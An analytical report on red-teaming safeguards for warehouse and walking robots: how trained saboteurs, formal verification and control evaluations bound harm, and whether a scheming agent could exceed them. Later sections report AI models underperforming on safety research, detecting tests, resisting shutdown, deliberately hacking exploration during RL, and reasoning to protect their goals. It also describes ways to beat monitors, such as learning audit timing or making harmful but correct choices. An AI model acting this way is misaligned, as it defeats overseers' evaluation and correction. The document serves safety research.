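If a policy fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of N episodes in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.1% and N = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So after 3,000 clean episodes, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the policy's failure rate is below about 0.1%.

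A test result covers only the policy tested, under the conditions of the test. If a saboteur fails to pull over a rack in 3,000 simulated shifts, it succeeds in fewer than about 0.1% of shifts. A different saboteur might succeed every time. Running the first one for another million shifts would give a more precise estimate of its success rate but no information about the second.

Testing every policy is impractical even for a simple robot. With ten possible observations and five actions, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, ways to assign one action to each observation. Testing each for 3,000 episodes would take about 29 billion episodes. That count excludes policies that use memory or randomness.

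If the ten observations are the complete state of the warehouse, an exact calculation avoids most of this work. Let W_t(s) be the greatest harm that any policy can still do from step t onwards, starting in state s. Then

W_t(s) = max over a of [ h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_safe(s′ | s, a) · W_{t+1}(s′) ],

where P_safe includes the safeguards' fixed responses. The evaluator starts at the last step and works backwards. Each step takes 50 small calculations, one for every pair of state and action, and the result at the first step is H*.

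In a real warehouse, the robot can't observe the whole state, so we have to replace s with everything the robot has observed so far, which makes the number of cases far larger. A useful shortcut is to do the calculation as if the attacker could see the whole state. Extra information can't reduce the most harm the attacker can do, so the result is an upper bound on H*. The bound may be far too high if the real robot can't tell when someone is watching.

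### More attackers and longer training

The easiest way to raise a lower bound on the worst case is to train several attackers and keep the best. *NashDreamer* (2026), a study of agents for games with hidden information, trained ten attackers that differed only in their random seed and reported the highest score instead of the average. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which deals with very large groups of agents, built its attackers using two RL algorithms and a simple rule that looks one step ahead.

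Running more seeds helps when a method finds the strongest attack only some of the time. If each run has a 30% chance of finding it, ten runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But if the method can't find the attack at all, more seeds won't help. The poker results suggest that a red team with ten runs should divide them between at least two quite different methods.

How the attackers share the training also matters. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, kept a group of candidate best responses and at first trained only the best-performing one. In some games, one candidate got ahead early and the rest never improved, so the group was no better than a single attacker. They fixed this by training all the candidates and giving the better ones more weight.

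The red team should also plot harm against the amount of training. If harm is 10, 18, 25 and 31 parcels a week after one, two, four and eight million steps, it is still rising, and the last number mostly reflects the size of the training budget. If harm is 38, 40, 40 and 40 at the same points, more of the same training probably won't help. A different attacker still might, as it did when some of the Go adversaries got stuck in local minima.

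The attacker's training curve is informative even when its final level isn't. Timbers and colleagues point out that a chess program that always resigns and a strong one with a single losing line of play are equally exploitable, because a best response beats both every time. The programs differ in how much training an attacker needs to find the win. In a warehouse, an attack that takes a thousand steps to learn is more worrying than an equally harmful one that takes a billion, at least if the robot would also have to learn it by trial and error.

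*NashDreamer* also includes a test for whether the search budget is too small. An attacker should do at least as well against a player as a copy of that player does, because the attacker could use the copy's policy. If it does worse, the search missed a better policy. Similarly, a saboteur that causes less harm than random actions, a short script or an older saboteur can't be the worst case.

### Checking the red team where the answer is known

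A red team can estimate how much it misses by attacking a small system that it can also solve exactly. Naboulsi (2026) did this with trained attackers in a simulated takeover auction in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* He mixed a nearly perfect strategy with random bids to create bidders of known exploitability, then trained attackers against each mixture. When the exact exploitability was 0.900, the attackers found 0.903 on average, slightly too high because of sampling noise. When it was 0.043, they found 0.039. The attackers missed more below about 0.04, and found only 0.011 when the exact value was 0.020.

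The method became less sensitive as the game grew. In a second version of the auction, each bidder receives several pieces of private information. Naboulsi could solve this version exactly for up to three pieces per bidder. When the exact value was 0.05, the attackers found 78% of it with one piece per bidder and 56% with three. The value below which the estimates became unreliable rose from about 0.04 to about 0.10.

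Naboulsi then moved to eight pieces, where the game is far too large to solve. Trained attackers found no gain against two RL-trained bidders. He infers that the bidders' exploitability is below about 0.04, and notes that this involves extrapolating from smaller games. Since the limit had already reached 0.10 with three pieces, 0.04 seems too optimistic. The result is probably compatible with an exploitability of up to 0.10, and perhaps somewhat more.

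A red team could similarly build a warehouse with four shelves and 20 deliveries, calculate H*, and train a saboteur there with its usual recipe. It could then report the saboteur's score divided by this exact maximum, as *AlphaExploitem* (2026) does when measuring how well an agent exploits weak poker players. A saboteur that reaches 80% in the small warehouse will probably reach a lower share in a larger one, and nobody knows how much lower, so it would be a mistake to estimate the full-size maximum by dividing the full-size result by 0.8.

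Exact solutions are now possible for systems with millions of situations. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that calculates exact exploitability in five games with 6 to 27 million situations each. It takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware, while the standard software ran out of memory on all five. Most earlier studies used games like Leduc poker, which has 936 situations. A red team could therefore calibrate its attackers on a model with millions of situations, if it can write down all the rules.

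For full-size systems, the red team can test its saboteur with planted weaknesses. For example, someone outside the team could make the monitor ignore the camera for two seconds after every battery change, and the team would find out only after training whether the saboteur had used the gap. Software that checks neural networks is already tested this way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a set of problems called SoundnessBench. Some of its networks have hidden failures that standard attack methods struggle to find, so any tool that declares one of those networks safe must be wrong.

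If the saboteur misses a planted weakness, the red team can't trust its harm figure. Finding every planted weakness is weaker evidence that the figure is reliable. If the saboteur finds ten out of ten, the red team can be 95% confident that it would find at least 74% of weaknesses of the same kind (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real weaknesses may also be harder to find than the ones a colleague thought to plant.

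### Proofs about small controllers

Formal verification works without an attacker. A verifier tries either to prove that a network has a given property for every input in a chosen range or to find an input in that range that breaks the property. A proof that the deployed robot's network never drives it into a marked zone would hold for every input in the range, even if the network contained a hidden trigger.

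Most verifiers work out limits on the output from limits on the input, and split the range when those limits are too loose. Take a small network that computes

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1, where the property to prove is that y is never negative. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y could be as low as −0.5 as far as these limits show. If the verifier splits the range at x = 0.5, the second term is 0 in the lower half, so y is at least 0. In the upper half, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5, so y is again at least 0. The two halves together prove the property.

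But the number of pieces can grow very quickly. Splitting each of 12 variables once gives 4,096 pieces. A Unitree G1 has 29 joints, and splitting each joint's angle and velocity once gives almost 3 × 10¹⁷. Real verifiers use far better splitting strategies, but *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) still reports that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can become unmanageable. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves that one common kind of stability check for neural controllers is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can be fast on every instance unless P = NP.

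The benchmarks in the 2026 competition show what sizes researchers currently work with.

| System | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Aircraft taxiing, with a network that generates camera images | 203,000 | 4 |
| Image classifier | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 |

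The image classifier is huge, but the tools only have to check small changes to particular pictures, which is much easier than checking whether a robot is safe in every situation its camera could show. The taxiing system uses a second network to generate images from four numbers, which avoids having to describe all possible images. Its proofs apply only to images that this network can produce.

A robot's actions also affect what it observes next, so checking one decision at a time isn't enough. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) calculate a set for each time step that contains every state the system could reach. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe from every allowed starting point. They tested their tool on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 time steps. It proved the required property in six of the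 eight problems where the property holds, and calculated the reachable states in the four where it doesn't. Neither their tool nor the five others could handle a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking problem with only four. Akinwande and colleagues say that current tools can't handle the network sizes and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

Progress could be quick. According to Ladner and colleagues, two researchers took two months to build the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, with Anthropic's Claude Code writing the code. Still, a walking humanoid is far beyond the problems in these studies, and faster programming doesn't stop the computation required from growing.

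A proof about one controller also doesn't cover other policies the robot might run after an update. To get a bound that holds for all policies, the evaluator can verify the safeguard while assuming that the robot may take any action. Akinwande and colleagues' equations already include a disturbance that can take any value in a given set at every step. If that set contains every action the robot can take, the reachable states cover every possible attack. The computed sets of reachable states will often be too loose to prove anything, but simple safeguards may not need such tools.

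Suppose a separate circuit applies a robot's brakes whenever a person is within 0.8 metres. The robot's top speed is 2 metres per second, the circuit reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the brakes slow the robot by 4 metres per second every second. The robot travels at most 0.2 metres before braking and 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres while braking, or 0.7 metres in total, so no policy can make it drive into a person who is standing still, provided the sensor works, the floor is dry and the robot can't tamper with the circuit. The robot could still pull a rack over onto someone from two metres away.

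## Could a scheming agent do more harm than the red team?

The calculation for the brake circuit covers every policy, including a scheming robot's. For most safeguards, the warehouse knows only how much damage its own saboteur did, say 40 ruined parcels a week, and has to decide whether a scheming robot could do worse. One can reasonably argue that it couldn't, but the argument depends on five premises, any of which could be false.

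### The argument

1. **Access.** The attack policy has at least the observations and actions that the scheming agent would have.
2. **Knowledge.** It embodies at least as much knowledge of the safeguards.
3. **Skill.** It is at least as good at causing harm.
4. **Coverage.** The harm function counts everything harmful that the scheming agent would do, at no less than its real cost.
5. **Match.** The test environment behaves like the real one.

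Let π_r be the red team's attack policy and π_s the scheming agent's policy. H(π) is still the total harm that the evaluators measure in the test, and D(π) is the damage that the owner would suffer in the real warehouse. The argument is then

H(π_r) ≥ H(π_s) ≥ D(π_s).

The first inequality follows from the premises about access, knowledge and skill, and the second from those about coverage and match. The earlier comparison of H_red with H_s used the same harm function and environment for both, which meant assuming coverage and match.

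The premises are sufficient but not necessary for the red team to do at least as much harm as a scheming robot. A scheming robot that cared mostly about staying trusted might do so little damage that even a clumsy, badly informed red team with a poor simulator would overestimate it. But nobody knows what a scheming robot would want, so an owner can't assume it would do so little damage.

### What the agent can observe and do

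Access is easiest to check for a small controller. For example, a saboteur built on the same network as a walking policy has the same inputs and outputs as that policy.

A fleet is harder to red-team than a single robot. Ten robots that share a map can each learn where the others have been, while a saboteur trained alone has no other robots to work with. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* lists coordination between all copies of an AI among the abilities that the group's control evaluations assume. For the warehouse, this means training the ten saboteurs as a team.

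One objection is that nobody can list everything an agent might use. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes models that passed messages to each other through an internal software repository. This objection is serious for an agent with a web browser but weak for a policy that can only move joints.

The red team can respond by giving the saboteurs more access than the real robots have, such as a direct link to each other. The extra access can't reduce the most harm the saboteurs could do, but an imperfectly trained attacker may still do less harm when it has more options, as the poker experiments suggested.

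### What the agent knows about the safeguards

Redwood Research also assumes that the AI knows exactly which safety measures are in use. This is similar to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A language model could learn about its safeguards from news reports, from training on the deploying company's internal documents, or by working out what a sensible company would do.

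A warehouse robot doesn't learn about its monitor by reading the news, and its saboteur doesn't need a description of the monitor, because millions of practice runs adapt the saboteur's weights to it. Practice can even teach the saboteur too much. If it trains on the same 50 simulated weeks that the evaluators use for the final test, it may memorise when the audits fall. Redwood Research's evaluations guard against this by letting the red team study the kind of input the AI will get, but not the particular inputs in the final test. In the warehouse, the evaluators could hold back some layouts and delivery schedules for the final test.

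The saboteur may also know too little. A robot that works in the building for two years could learn that the night supervisor is always late on Mondays, a habit the simulator may not include. The red team should put real shift records into the simulator, but it will still miss any habit that nobody recorded.

### How good the agent is at causing harm

Redwood Research trains the AI to attack and measures how often its attacks succeed, rather than assuming it is highly skilled. It reasons that if evaluators credited the AI with every harmful action it could conceivably output, nearly every system would fail and there would be nothing left to plan.

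This relies mostly on the measurement, which can be wrong in both directions. It will be too low if the AI can hide its ability, and too high if the training teaches the AI new skills. To detect the second error, the evaluators need many different tasks, some of which they keep out of training. If the robot practises pulling over one rack 100,000 times, its success with that rack is a poor guide to what it could do with a new one.

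A saboteur that has learned to crush parcels with its gripper may also never discover that it can crush them overnight by stacking heavy crates on light ones. The red team could add a hand-written script for stacking, but only if someone thinks of it.

### Whether the harm function covers the right things

A narrow harm function can miss most of the damage, as it did with the saboteur that ignored the fire exit. Tasks with many correct solutions raise a further problem, which AISI calls exploitable search. A misaligned AI could keep choosing solutions that are correct but also harmful, for example because they create openings for later attacks. A warehouse has hundreds of acceptable places for a pallet. A robot that always picked the one nearest the exit route would make no mistake on any single delivery, but after a month the route might be too narrow for a stretcher.

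The premise doesn't require anyone to know the scheming agent's aim, because the harm function only has to count the damage the agent does in pursuing it. If the robot's aim is to drive in circles at night, and this does no damage, the red team can ignore it.

The red team can also avoid guessing which kind of harm the robot would prefer. Let H_k(π) be the amount of harm of kind k, such as broken parcels or minutes with the exit blocked, and let w_k be the cost the owner puts on each unit. Then

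Σ_k w_k · H_k(π_s) ≤ Σ_k w_k · max_π H_k(π),

because the scheming robot can't exceed the maximum for any single kind. Suppose one saboteur ruins 40 parcels and another blocks the exit for 300 minutes, and the owner counts a blocked minute as a tenth of a parcel. The total is 40 + 30 = 70. If both saboteurs are as good as possible, no robot can do more than 70 units of these two harms, whatever it wants. The true maximum is probably lower, since a robot parked at the exit isn't breaking parcels.

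Harm that comes later is harder to measure. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines schemers as AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such an agent might do no damage during a test week and use the time to get into a better position. The harm function would have to reward the position itself, such as having the keys to the loading dock, and someone would have to decide how many broken parcels to count that as.

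### Whether the test matches the real warehouse

A large and growing worry about ordinary safety tests is that an AI may recognise the test and behave well. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often detected when it was being evaluated. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, had early access and concluded that this made its own tests much less useful.

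This problem affects control evaluations less. The attack policy attacks whether or not it can detect that the warehouse is simulated, because its reward for harm is the same either way. It still matters whether the attack would do the same damage in the real building.

Rare events are a good example. Suppose the power fails once every two years, and a hostile robot could ruin 2,000 parcels in the dark. That averages about 19 parcels a week. If the simulator never cuts the power, the red team can't discover this attack. Its figure of 40 a week is still higher than the average harm from a robot that attacks only during power cuts, so the owner could safely rely on 40 as an average. But the owner would be badly wrong to plan for at most 40 in any one week. Evaluators who think of power cuts can fix this by simulating them.

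### Reasons to think the red team overstates the danger

The saboteur can be caught throughout its first 10,000 simulated weeks and still go on training, while a real robot might get no further attempts after it is first caught. Suppose an attack takes 50 attempts to learn and each attempt carries a 5% chance of discovery. A robot that had to practise on the job would get through all 50 undetected only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). It would do better if it could practise somewhere else or work the attack out in advance, but an ordinary RL agent mostly learns by trying.

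The saboteur is also rewarded for harm and nothing else. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, distinguishes agents that researchers explicitly reward for deceiving an observer from agents that come to fake good behaviour without any such reward. A trained saboteur is the first kind and a scheming agent is the second. The scheming robot would have been rewarded for deliveries throughout its training, so any skill at sabotage would have to come from learning to deliver. A robot that can place a crate gently can probably also place it badly, but it would have had no practice at making the result look like an accident.

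Finally, the saboteur never has to hide its aim during training. Carlsmith gives several reasons why hiding it might hurt a schemer's performance. The schemer has to work out that good behaviour now serves its goal later, and keep checking whether an opportunity has arrived. Both take up capacity that an honest agent could use for the task. Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure. A walking policy may already be under such pressure, with only 20 milliseconds for each decision.

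Training might also change a schemer's hidden goal. Carlsmith imagines spending a million years stacking bricks in a desert to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting every neuron to improve the stacking. It isn't obvious that his preferences among charities would stay the same. A schemer whose goal drifted might still be dangerous, but it would have gone to the effort of scheming without protecting its original goal.

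Redwood Research admits it is somewhat uncomfortable assuming such a capable attacker. In one study, its researchers used a graphics processor to calculate the attacking AI's best strategy, though Redwood calls it basically absurd to think that the AI could solve the same problem in its head. They used this strategy anyway because every other assumption seemed more arbitrary.

These points make a good case that the red team's figure is too high for an agent that learns mainly by practice. The failed attempts to produce a treacherous turn without planting it also support this, since the agents had every incentive to turn on the shopkeeper but never learned how. However, nobody seems to have measured how far the figure is too high. To do that, evaluators would need an agent that became hostile without being trained to, so that they could compare its harm with a saboteur's.

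### Reasons to think it understates the danger

The red team's training can get stuck before it finds the best attack, as the poker and chess experiments suggest. A scheming agent wouldn't necessarily get stuck in the same place, because it would have learned differently.

A trained attacker may also fail to adapt. It learns one attack on one version of the warehouse, and if someone moves the shelves, it may drive into a wall where the gap used to be. In the Go experiments, the adversary that reliably beat KataGo rarely beat Leela Zero, but Pelrine, who understood the idea behind the attack, beat both programs. A scheming agent with that kind of understanding would still be dangerous after the shelves had moved.

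The most important reason is that a more general agent could plan an attack it had never practised. Even agents trained by plain RL, without language or a built-in search, show some evidence of planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's internal activity looks like a search in which it forms plans for the boxes and evaluates them using an implicitly learned model of the game. It also formed successful plans in unusual levels, including ones with extra boxes and targets.

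This is planning for the goal the agent trained on, so it isn't evidence that the agent could switch to a harmful one. But it weakens the argument that an RL agent can only do what it has practised. A robot with a good enough internal model of how pallets fall might not need 100,000 attempts to work out how to tip one over.

Safety testing can also make the remaining schemers more skilful on average. Redwood Research points out that training against scheming shifts probability from incompetent schemers to competent ones. Suppose 80 of 100 hostile agents are clumsy and 20 are skilled, and the company's tests catch 90% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the skilled ones. Only 26 hostile agents would remain, but 18 of them would be skilled, so the skilled share would rise from 20% to 69%. A red team that modelled its attacker on the typical hostile agent from before testing would underestimate the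 typical one that remains.

For a walking policy or a simple delivery robot, the reasons to expect an overestimate seem clearly stronger. Such agents get nearly all their skill from practice, and the saboteur gets far more relevant practice than a schemer would. Practice matters less for an agent that can reason about situations it hasn't met, so the reasons to expect an underestimate could easily be stronger. It is hard to say how well an agent must reason for that to be the case.

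### When the attacker starts from the suspect's own weights

A red team often builds its saboteur by retraining the deployed robot, partly because it wants to measure the robot's own skills. This is a problem if the robot might already be scheming. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) uses its title term for an agent strategically altering its exploration during RL training to influence the outcome. A robot that does this may never try the attack the red team wants it to learn, and the low harm figure would then make the safeguards look better than they are.

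RL often fails to find an attack even when the model isn't deliberately holding back, and the harm curve is flat whether or not it is. Under the definition that Jang and colleagues propose, an exploration hacker already has the ability to succeed, and would do so if the task were phrased slightly differently or after a small change to its weights.

They also list five requirements for exploration hacking: the agent has to recognise that it is in RL training, tend to reason strategically, be able to find a strategy that works, act on it, and keep doing so despite training against it. A network that turns joint readings into joint targets doesn't meet even the first requirement, though a language model might meet several. Jang and colleagues deliberately built language models that resisted RL in this way, and found that some current models, given enough information about their training, reason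 explicitly about doing the same. AISI still lists it as an open question whether exploration hacking occurs in practice.

The red team doesn't have to rely on the agent's own exploration. When Jang and colleagues trained their resistant models on examples of good solutions, the models quickly regained the missing ability. This is another reason to begin a saboteur's training with a scripted attack, as long as someone can write one.

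The red team can also train a second attacker from fresh weights. A randomly initialised network has no aim to protect, so it has no reason to underperform deliberately. However, it lacks the deployed robot's skills and may never catch up on a difficult task. If the fresh attacker still ruins 40 parcels a week and the retrained robot ruins 5, the evaluators should report at least 40 and find out why the retrained robot did less damage.

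If the deployed robot learns sabotage more slowly than a fresh network, the cause could be an old value network or too little randomness. To check, the evaluators could teach both networks a harmless new job of similar difficulty, such as stacking crates in an unusual pattern. If the deployed robot learned the stacking faster than the fresh network but the sabotage much more slowly, an innocent explanation would be harder to believe. This wouldn't prove scheming, because the robot's original training may have discouraged dropping things far more than it discouraged odd stacking.

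Something similar has already happened to researchers who used a language model for safety work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), an OpenAI researcher was using GPT-6 Astra to help evaluate sabotage by AI models, and the project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to a different model. OpenAI then ran matched coding tests, in which Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The gap grew from close to zero at the start of Astra's RL training to six points.

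OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. Marcus Williams, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, gives a simpler explanation: the model treats these tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. This fits the finding that telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. The motive makes little difference to a red team's result, because an over-cautious model and a scheming one could both perform poorly as saboteurs, which would lead the owner to underestimate the harm.

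### Could today's RL agents scheme at all?

Carlsmith assumes an AI that makes and carries out plans using some model of the world, and names three further conditions for scheming. The AI must have situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. It must care about what happens after the episode ends. And it must aim for high reward now because it expects this to give itself or other AIs power that will serve its goal later.

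Carlsmith uses a robot butler to show how situational awareness could arise by default. The butler needs to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, what time it is to make appointments, and what it can and can't do to accept the right tasks. The warehouse robot needs some of this information, such as its position and battery level, but its job doesn't require it to represent the fact that engineers trained it or could train it again. An agent can behave differently in front of a supervisor without representing either fact, as the agents that took forbidden shortcuts did.

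An agent can come to care about what happens after an episode simply because engineers are wrong about where the episode ends. Carlsmith distinguishes what engineers call an episode from the period over which training actually pushes the agent to do well, and notes that even very simple agents trained by Q-learning have ended up optimising across episodes. Suppose the engineers count each day as an episode but leave the parcels where they are overnight. A robot that arranges today's parcels to make tomorrow's deliveries easier might then earn more in the long run, and training could reinforce the habit. This robot would be looking beyond its official episode but still within the period that its training rewards, and it wouldn't be scheming.

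These agents seem far from meeting the remaining condition. To behave well for the sake of later power, a robot would need some concept of being deployed, trusted and given more freedom. The Sokoban agent does plan, but only about boxes. Game players, joint controllers and delivery robots of the kind described here almost certainly can't scheme in Carlsmith's sense, and there seems to be no published case of one doing so. Carlsmith's estimate of about a 25% probability of scheming applies to a very different kind of model, one that is goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better than humans and trained on a wide range of long real-world tasks.

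The recent evidence all concerns language models. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that, in tests OpenAI ran with Apollo Research, its o3 model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information 13% of the time before special training and 0.4% afterwards. OpenAI said it had no evidence that deployed models could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways, and warned that some of the improvement might come from models recognising that they were being tested.

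A year later, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reported behaviour closer to Carlsmith's conditions. GLM-5.3, a language model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might change its future behaviour through training. Nobody had asked it to, and the test environments didn't mention training. In the examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared. A forum post, *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026), groups this with similar behaviour in other models as "sparks of scheming", meaning elements of scheming that don't yet combine into full scheming.

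Højmark and Newman guess that this reasoning grew out of the model's efforts to work out what would be rewarded during RL. If they are right, RL can push an agent towards situational awareness once the agent is general enough to think about its own training. A warehouse robot would then lack only the general knowledge to do this, and robots are starting to get that knowledge from the language models that run them.

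Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a small demonstration in which a language model controlling a robot dog on patrol sometimes acted to prevent a person from shutting it down. This is much weaker evidence of scheming than it may appear. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, notes that Google DeepMind researchers examined Palisade's earlier tests, which involved no robot, and thought ambiguous instructions explained the results better than a drive for self-preservation. In the robot version, clear instructions to allow shutdown made the behaviour less common but didn't eliminate it in simulated trials.

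Google DeepMind has also proposed a way to rule out scheming by a particular model. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out facts about its deployment and reason about oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely couldn't scheme successfully. The tests are for models that reason in language, so they can't be used on a joint controller, but by the same logic, an agent with no way to represent its overseers can't plan around them.

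### Testing for an agent that doesn't exist yet

If the warehouse's present robot can't scheme, its scheming does no harm, so the red team's estimate of that harm can't be too low. That would be a poor reason to be satisfied with the test. The robot could still be hostile if a supplier planted a backdoor, and in that case a red-team saboteur with the same body and skills is a fairly good stand-in.

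For scheming, the red team stands in for some future robot, so the skill premise becomes a guess. The evaluators can measure how well today's network attacks after retraining, but a robot able to scheme would almost by definition be more capable. It would plan better and probably handle parcels better too. With the same safeguards and the same red team, a saboteur built from today's robot might ruin 40 parcels a week, and one built from its successor might ruin 90.

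Redwood Research expects something like this to happen in stages. The earliest schemers may be too incompetent to justify its generous assumptions. Later ones may fit those assumptions well enough for control evaluations to be useful, and even later ones may be far too capable for the assumptions to hold. A harm figure could therefore be too high for one generation of robots and too low for the next.

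The red team can get some warning by training saboteurs of several sizes. If networks with one, four and sixteen million parameters ruin 38, 40 and 41 parcels a week, the safeguards are probably limiting the damage, and a somewhat better attacker may not do much more. If they ruin 10, 20 and 40, the saboteur's skill is the limit, and the owner should expect the damage to rise with the next robot. In either case, damage could still jump suddenly when an agent becomes able to plan attacks it has never tried. The owner should repeat the test whenever the robot's model changes, and for the worst harms rely on limits that don't depend on the attacker's skill, such as bolting the racks to the floor.
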